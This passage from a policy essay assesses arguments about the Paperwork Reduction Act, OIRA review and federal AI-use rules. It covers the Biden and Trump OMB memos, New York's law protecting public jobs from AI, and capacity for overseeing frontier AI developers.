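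GAO looked at an earlier stage, the review inside each agency. The Act requires a senior official to certify that every form meets ten standards, such as avoiding duplication and using plain language. Agencies certified about 98 percent of their forms. GAO examined 12 approved collections at four agencies and found that support for the certifications was missing or partial in 66 of 101 instances. Eleven of the 12 files contained no support for the plain-language certification. The IRS used the same sentence for all three of its forms, saying it had tried to eliminate duplication "wherever possible."

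None of the 12 reviews reduced burden. The IRS and the Environmental Protection Agency did better with separate programs in which staff chose a few forms, consulted the people who used them, and examined whether each item was necessary. The IRS reported savings of more than 200 million hours since 2002. Nearly half of that came from raising the income thresholds at which taxpayers had to file certain schedules, a change in policy rather than form design.

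These findings partly support Pahlka, since agencies with committed leaders and expert staff achieved more than routine review did. But agencies also conducted the perfunctory reviews. Reviewers told GAO that management gave the work low priority and few resources. Ending OIRA's role would not by itself change that. Koontz recommended better reviews and suggested pilot projects modeled on the two successful programs.

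### Nitze's examples from Veterans Affairs

Nitze's most serious charge is about a checkbox the VA proposed adding to its disability application so that applicants could enroll in health care at the same time. The application already contained everything needed to decide whether a veteran qualified for health care. Nitze says OIRA took nearly a year to reply that the change was "non-substantive" and did not need its approval. In the meantime, she writes, a backlog of health care enrollments grew and an estimated 307,000 veterans died.

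The number comes from a 2015 investigation, which does not support her use of it as a count of veterans who died waiting because of the PRA. The VA inspector general's *Review of Alleged Mismanagement at the Health Eligibility Center* found about 867,000 pending records, of which more than 307,000 belonged to people whom Social Security had reported as dead. The data were too poor to show how many of the pending records came from applications for health care. The inspector general's later *Review of Alleged Irregularities with the Health Eligibility Center's 365-Day Response Letters* noted that pending records often did not represent veterans actively seeking enrollment. The inspector general blamed bad data management and weak procedures.

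The checkbox is a good example even without the deaths, because it is absurd to wait almost a year to learn that you need no approval. Nitze also says it took more than 180 days to clear a form adding same-sex partners after a Supreme Court decision required the change. When she proposed a single online application that would show each veteran only the relevant questions, she was told to submit every possible version for public comment, which was mathematically impossible.

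Some of her other complaints have less to do with the Act. The VA kept veterans' addresses in 83 databases that did not share updates, so it sent important letters to the wrong place. Repealing the Act would not connect those databases. Nitze faults OIRA for never noticing the problem, but she also says that OIRA cannot see the databases.

### Repairing the Act

Mechanick's examples disprove Nitze's claim that OIRA's process achieves "exactly zero" of the Act's 11 stated purposes. Truck drivers once had to file an inspection report even when they found no defects, which was the case for about 95 percent of reports. OIRA staff noticed this during a PRA review and worked with the regulators to drop the requirement. Another OIRA official, Kyle Gardiner, helped the Social Security Administration put its disability recertification online and prefill answers people had already given.

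OIRA can also spot duplication between agencies. Customs and the Coast Guard collected overlapping data from ships arriving in the country, and neither had much reason to study the other's forms. Many of these cases come from Revesz, who ran OIRA, so the selection favors OIRA. Mechanick himself accepts Shapiro's rough estimate that review improves only a few hundred out of a few thousand collections a year.

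Mechanick therefore wants fewer and better reviews. He would let approvals last five years instead of three, which could cut renewals by up to 40 percent. He would also replace the current two comment periods with a single 30-day period, which he estimates would cut clearance time by more than two-thirds. Agencies that regularly update a form in response to user feedback could skip public comment. OMB would also gain the power to exempt whole categories of forms by binding rule, which should reassure agency lawyers who distrust guidance.

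Mechanick would keep the ten-person threshold. Buck, writing for the Good Science Project, proposes raising it to 1,000, partly because the Act also slows studies of whether government programs work. Mechanick replies that even a threshold of 50 could let an agency send burdensome demands to most states, or to every major AI company in the country, without outside review.

Shapiro agrees that clearance has become a box-checking exercise, but he thinks the government should improve it. Shapiro (2026), in *Two Key Steps to Get Rid of the Sludge*, wants OIRA to concentrate on forms that impose burdens without a good reason. He thinks businesses and people on benefits could unite behind this reform, though he concedes that the Trump administration's support for Medicaid work requirements makes this difficult in the short run.

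Moynihan sees a way the Act might help people on benefits. In April 2022 OMB told agencies to count the time applicants spend learning the rules and collecting documents, and to describe the stress a form can cause. These costs are close to the three he and Herd had identified. Agencies also had to consider whether the law strictly required each burden. In *Transforming the Paperwork Reduction Act to tackle administrative burden*, Moynihan welcomed the guidance as an attempt to turn a "constraining" law into an "enabling" one. The results seem modest so far. Three years later, Mechanick found that agencies still relied overwhelmingly on burden hours and had generally not tried to measure the other costs systematically.

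The reformers agree with the repealers more than their headlines suggest. Until Congress acts, Nitze would have OIRA use its existing pilot powers to exempt agencies that attest to testing their forms with users. Mechanick would replace public comment with user feedback in many cases. The two groups disagree about whether anyone outside the agency should still have a say. Mechanick quotes the technologist Erie Meyer, who once heard a senior engineer, new to government, suggest adding a bunch of questions because they would produce interesting data. Meyer thought of the librarians who help people fill in forms, and concluded that the Act should stay. An agency with good designers might stop that engineer without OIRA's help, but many agencies lack them.

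### Exemptions in place of reform

Congress has mostly responded by exempting particular programs from the Act. Mechanick (2025), in *Don't just poke holes in the PRA*, counts 56 bills with exemptions introduced from 2013 to 2018 and 241 from 2019 to 2024. Eight became law in the first period and 16 in the second. Their sponsors range from Elizabeth Warren to Ted Cruz. One of the laws, the 21st Century Cures Act, lets the health department waive the PRA in a public health emergency, and the first Trump administration used that power liberally during the pandemic.

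Nitze reasons that if a program needs an exemption to work, the law should not apply to other programs either. Mechanick also sees the exemptions as a sign that the Act is failing, but he thinks they make the problem worse. Nobody keeps a central list of them, so OIRA cannot tell whether an exempt form duplicates another. Each exemption also leaves the old system in place with slightly less to review, while full repeal would at least force the executive branch to build a replacement.

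Shapiro wrote in December 2025 that Congress had not meaningfully reformed the Act since 1995. No general bill to repair or repeal it appears to have made progress by late 2026.

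## Process overload and government's ability to use and oversee AI

While Congress left the PRA unchanged, the White House wrote new rules for how federal agencies could use AI. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and OMB followed with detailed instructions in March 2024. Pahlka thought the safeguards sounded reasonable, but she expected them to become more rigid as they passed through the bureaucracy, until they stopped agencies from using AI even where it was safe. She made this argument to a Senate committee in January 2024, in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (Pahlka 2024), and developed it that September in her essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, "AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity."

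### From safeguards to barricades

Pahlka's argument starts with the cascade, in which each layer of government turns a presidential order into its own stricter memo. Her testimony describes an extreme case that began in 1996, when Congress told OMB to give agencies broad guidance on making software systems work together. One component served as an example, which offices further down turned into a recommendation and then a requirement. The team writing software for new GPS satellites could not get permission to remove the component, even though it broke the software and the project was years late and billions of dollars over budget.

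Approvals are also slow compared with the pace of AI. Pahlka cites a GAO finding that notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers the public's comments, takes four years on average. If consulting the public about an AI system took that long, the system would be out of date before anyone could use it.

New safeguards can also conflict with old ones. Biden's order called for studies of how AI affects different groups of people. Those studies could run into the same privacy and paperwork laws that helped leave 21 of 25 agencies short of data for their racial equity plans. Pahlka adds in her testimony that vendors control some of the data agencies need.

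Agencies also have too few people who can tell a risky use of AI from a harmless one. Lawyers, compliance officers and oversight staff far outnumber technologists. The order gave every agency a chief AI officer, but Pahlka says much of the job is vetting purchases and writing more guidance, which adds another layer of process.

She concludes that the safeguards will work as "barricades," and that an agency's competence matters far more than the strictness of its rules. She wants some rules, but she compares adjusting them while ignoring competence to obsessing over the safety features of cars and never teaching anyone to drive. Doing nothing also has drawbacks, because many decisions made without AI are bad. She told the Senate that one in six decisions on eligibility for food stamps was wrong in substance, and that the error rate was 44 percent including procedural mistakes.

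### Envelopes and "algorithms"

The Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Pahlka thought the White House guidance seemed to require it to let people opt out of having a machine read an envelope, and to let them appeal the machine's reading. She asked why anyone should be able to do either, and thought that pausing the machines until the Postal Service complied would cripple the agency.

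The final instructions are unlikely to restrict the use of AI to sort mail. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applied its safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety, and told agencies to consider whether the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action. OMB's earlier draft (2023) applied a looser test to a long list of activities, which was whether AI would "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome, but the list did not mention sorting mail. Under both versions, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard that would seriously impede critical operations.

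But waivers also required paperwork. The officer had to write a risk assessment for the specific system and report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to certify every year that the waiver was still valid. Agencies also had to review every use of AI, even routine ones, to decide whether the safeguards applied. A nervous officer might well have found it easier to apply them all. So although Pahlka's example describes the rules poorly, it is a plausible prediction of how officials would behave.

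Pahlka reports that in 2023 a policymaker in charge of a program that analyzes health data told researchers that certain programs submitting data could not use "algorithms." Algorithms are basic to any statistical analysis, so the ban would have prevented the program's core work. The mistake did not last. The story shows that fear of AI can produce an absurd rule, but Pahlka does not name the agency or count similar cases, so it does not show that this happens often.

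The four-year average probably exaggerates the delay, because a rulemaking produces binding law that may have to survive lawsuits, and OMB asked for much less. According to Mondaq's *White House Finalizes AI Risk Management Standards for Federal Agencies*, agencies had to consult affected communities and use the feedback "to inform agency decision-making regarding the AI." PRA clearance may be a closer comparison, and it usually takes six to nine months. That is still longer than the four months Pahlka gives an AI system before it is outdated. But four months is a strange lifespan to assume for all AI, since her own best example, AI that reads envelopes, has been in use for 60 years.

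Pahlka also worried about a clause in the draft on "negative feedback," which implied that agencies must consider dropping an AI system if members of the public objected to it. A cautious office could have let any complaint stop a project. She told ChinaTalk that she and Daniel Ho sent OMB a letter making her argument while it was working on the guidance. OMB softened the clause. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* explains that an agency had to stop using an AI system only if it assessed the feedback and concluded that the system did more harm than good. Pahlka acknowledged the change but still expected risk-averse staff to treat complaints as vetoes.

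Her point about equity studies is stronger. The final memo required agencies to check whether AI that affected people's rights worked much worse for some demographic groups, and to stop using it for decisions if they could not reduce the risk of discrimination. An agency with no data on its applicants' race cannot do this check properly. However, the study of 25 agencies examined plans under the 2021 equity order. It found an obstacle but did not identify any AI system that an agency had abandoned because of it.

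### After the Biden rules

The government replaced the policy before Pahlka's prediction could be fully tested. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to adopt the safeguards or stop using the AI in question, and some could ask for another year. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 (Koonin 2026), and OMB replaced its memo in April, four months after the deadline.

The replacement directs agencies to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI. According to AGORA's summary, *Memo 25-21* (2025), it also requires each agency to have an AI strategy, a chief AI officer and risk management for "high-impact" uses. Much of the structure Pahlka worried about therefore survived under an administration that wanted agencies to move faster.

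Agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70 percent more than the year before, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*. Part of the rise may reflect better reporting, because participation in the inventory has nearly doubled since 2023. The inventory also counts a small pilot and a nationwide system as one use each. Even so, this much growth suggests that the bureaucracy is not too frightened to use AI.

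Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that government is adopting AI, but slowly, and partly blamed data privacy rules and freedom-of-information laws. In 2026 Pahlka told ChinaTalk that some contractors' programmers may not be using AI coding tools, partly because nobody has clarified the policy. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, which draws on the training of 250,000 public servants, reports that they need help learning what is allowed as well as how to use the tools.

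These accounts suggest that Pahlka was right about the obstacles but gave too much weight to the new AI rules. The White House loosened those rules, but older procedures and uncertainty still slow agencies down. The research group Forethought considers slow adoption a danger in itself. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, it urges people to prepare for a federal government that has become largely ineffective.

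### Adoption and accountability

Others worry that agencies are adopting AI faster than anyone can hold them accountable for it. In March 2025 a coalition led by the ACLU (2025) asked OMB to keep two of the Biden memo's protections: plain-language public inventories and notice to people whom an AI system had harmed. Someone who loses a benefit can hardly challenge an algorithm's part in the decision without knowing that an algorithm was used.

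People outside the left share this concern. Sill (2026), writing for the libertarian Reason Foundation in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, calls for clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability, including for vendors' systems. In *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*, Ponak credits Pahlka and other reformers with the idea that good service builds trust. He warns that AI could also destroy trust through wrong decisions, unexplained denials and confident misinformation on a large scale.

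Pahlka's food stamp figures are a partial reply, because a safeguard that delays a better system leaves people with the old errors. But the figures do not show that AI would make fewer mistakes, and a faulty system can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. Agencies have to test a system to find out how well it works. Pahlka agrees, and noted in her testimony that a model developed on one hospital's patients can perform very differently at another. The Biden memo also required testing in real conditions, continuous monitoring and a human review at least once a year. She and the critics want much of the same work done, but they disagree about whether ordering an agency to do it will produce real tests or only documents describing them.

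Ramos (2026) writes in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* that a significant share of government AI is used to detect fraud, noncompliance and operational risk. Meanwhile, eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits a year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. An agency could adopt AI quickly and competently but use it to police applicants, without reducing administrative burden.

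### Flexible money and software contracts

When congressional staff wanted to improve an agency, Pahlka suggested a working capital fund, a flexible fund that shows what enablement could mean in practice. The agency had to decide what to spend on each project long before anyone understood what the project needed. The fund would let it respond to needs as they became clear. Pahlka calls this a first step and admits that it might not help with AI at all.

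Pahlka explains in her testimony why flexible money matters for software. Agencies usually fund a "project." They write the requirements, hire a contractor to build the system, then cut the staff to a maintenance crew. The software ages until Congress has to pay for an expensive modernization. Pahlka prefers a "product" model, in which a small permanent team tests the riskiest parts first and keeps improving the system. Her graphs of the two models' costs use invented numbers, so they illustrate her claim but don't prove it. Agencies cannot switch to this model unless Congress provides steady funding.

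Purchasing rules cause similar trouble. Jez Humble, an early recruit to 18F, once tried to buy cloud computing, which customers pay for by usage. The contracting officer needed a fixed quantity. After two hours he told Humble how federal contracting works: "We put in an order for 100 sandbags, we get 100 sandbags." Humble eventually got the service, but on worse terms than a private company would have had. AI fits this system even less well because it keeps changing after the agency buys it.

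AI has also made software much cheaper to write, but Pahlka told ChinaTalk that government contracts do not reflect this. She expects it will be decades before government pays less, and thinks prices may rise first. She gave no figures, and competition among vendors could prove her wrong. She told Conversations with Tyler that unless government gains more expertise of its own, it may end up handing whole operations to private companies along with the software.

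Contracting staff also need to see differences between AI models that don't show up in the price. Carvao, in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy*, notes that agencies may use AI to summarize documents or review public comments. A new vendor's model may differ from the old one in what it detects and what it misses.

### AI for pruning rules

Pahlka has become keener on AI in government since she wrote *Recoding America*. One reason she gave Big Think in late 2025 is that language models can help clear away old rules. She doubts that anyone could cut the unemployment insurance regulations to a workable size without using language models. San Francisco's municipal code is 16 million words long, and language models have helped count the city's boards and commissions and the reports the code requires.

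That is valuable, but it is mostly searching and counting. The city cannot tell from a list of required reports which ones somebody still needs. On ChinaTalk, Pahlka said of AI, "It can rewrite the law, but it cannot get that law passed." But she thinks a draft would help. Nobody has said how long the unemployment rules should be, so no politician has had to accept or reject a shorter version.

In her Senate testimony, Pahlka warned against using AI merely to interpret existing rules. This would help overworked staff at first, but government could become so complicated that only machines could interpret it. She wants AI to propose much simpler rules and Congress to enact them.

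The economist James Broughel is less hopeful, arguing in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that if agencies' incentives don't change, they may use AI to produce better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. If he is right, AI could help agencies add procedure faster than reformers can remove it. Rules about AI may also need pruning. StateScoop's *States could use AI to keep their own AI policies* (2026) reports that the Aspen Policy Academy has suggested an AI-assisted tool to help states find outdated AI policies.

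### New York's law on public jobs

Pahlka worries that governments will lock in restrictions before they understand what AI can do. On ChinaTalk, she gave the example of New York, which she said had passed a law "saying you cannot change a public servant's job because of AI." She called the law a terrible mistake.

The law is narrower than her description, though still strict. Under the amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8831*, AI may not cause public employees to lose their jobs, hours, pay or benefits, and employers may not transfer employees' "existing duties and functions" to an AI system. Employers can still alter jobs in other ways or give AI work that nobody does yet. The law covers state agencies, local governments, school districts and public universities. It expires on July 1, 2028, a rare provision that addresses Pahlka's complaint that governments never clean up old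 rules.

New York's ban on transferring duties would obstruct a change Pahlka hopes for. She told Conversations with Tyler that AI could take over food stamp workers' paperwork, giving them time to listen to clients, though she expected some workers to lose their jobs. Under the ban, an employer could not transfer that paperwork to a system the law covers, even if every worker stayed on at full pay.

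The Manhattan Institute, which opposes the law, notes that it applies only to AI whose predictions, recommendations or decisions directly affect the public, and that it excludes basic automation. A tool that helps a clerk draft letters might be exempt. But the institute expects agencies to read the law broadly, because wrongly treating a tool as exempt could bring a union complaint, which is another example of the cascade of rigidity. The institute has found no formal disputes under the law so far, but such complaints can take a year or more to become public.

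The unions see the law as a reasonable protection. PEF (2024), which represents state employees, called it "a rational and thoughtful approach to managing the state workforce." CSEA celebrated the law's extension to local government workers in *Legislative Victory* (2026). It had already filed a complaint against the Nassau County district attorney's office, alleging that automated systems had taken over case entry and cut its members' overtime.

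The New York bill began in 2023 as a set of safeguards for the public, including impact assessments and human review. Legislators twice enacted versions of these safeguards, which critics of fast AI adoption want, and both times repealed them before they took effect. The state kept the job protections that alarm Pahlka and extended them to nearly every public employer.

### Oversight of private developers

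Pahlka's 2024 essay is "exclusively" about AI within government operations, which is a different problem from governing the companies that build AI. She has said little about those companies. On Conversations with Tyler, she said that AI, unlike earlier transformative technologies, did not come out of government research, so officials do not really understand it. She added that the relationship between the companies and the US government still had to be worked out, but did not propose how.

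Applying her argument to oversight is therefore an inference, though part of it has independent support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes a proposal for a federal body, CAISI, to evaluate the most advanced models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point about states, which are passing AI laws without the expertise to carry them out. Slow hiring would weaken such overseers, and waiting for PRA clearance could also weaken them if they wanted to survey many companies.

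Pahlka's warning about over-caution applies less easily to AI companies. Officials have reasons to be too cautious, but a company racing its competitors to release a model has strong reasons to hurry, so a strict rule may correct its incentives where it would worsen an agency's. When an agency waits four years to use a good tool, the public goes without a better service, but delaying the release of a dangerous model may prevent harm. Someone could accept her whole case for freeing officials from procedure and still want demanding rules for the companies those officials oversee.
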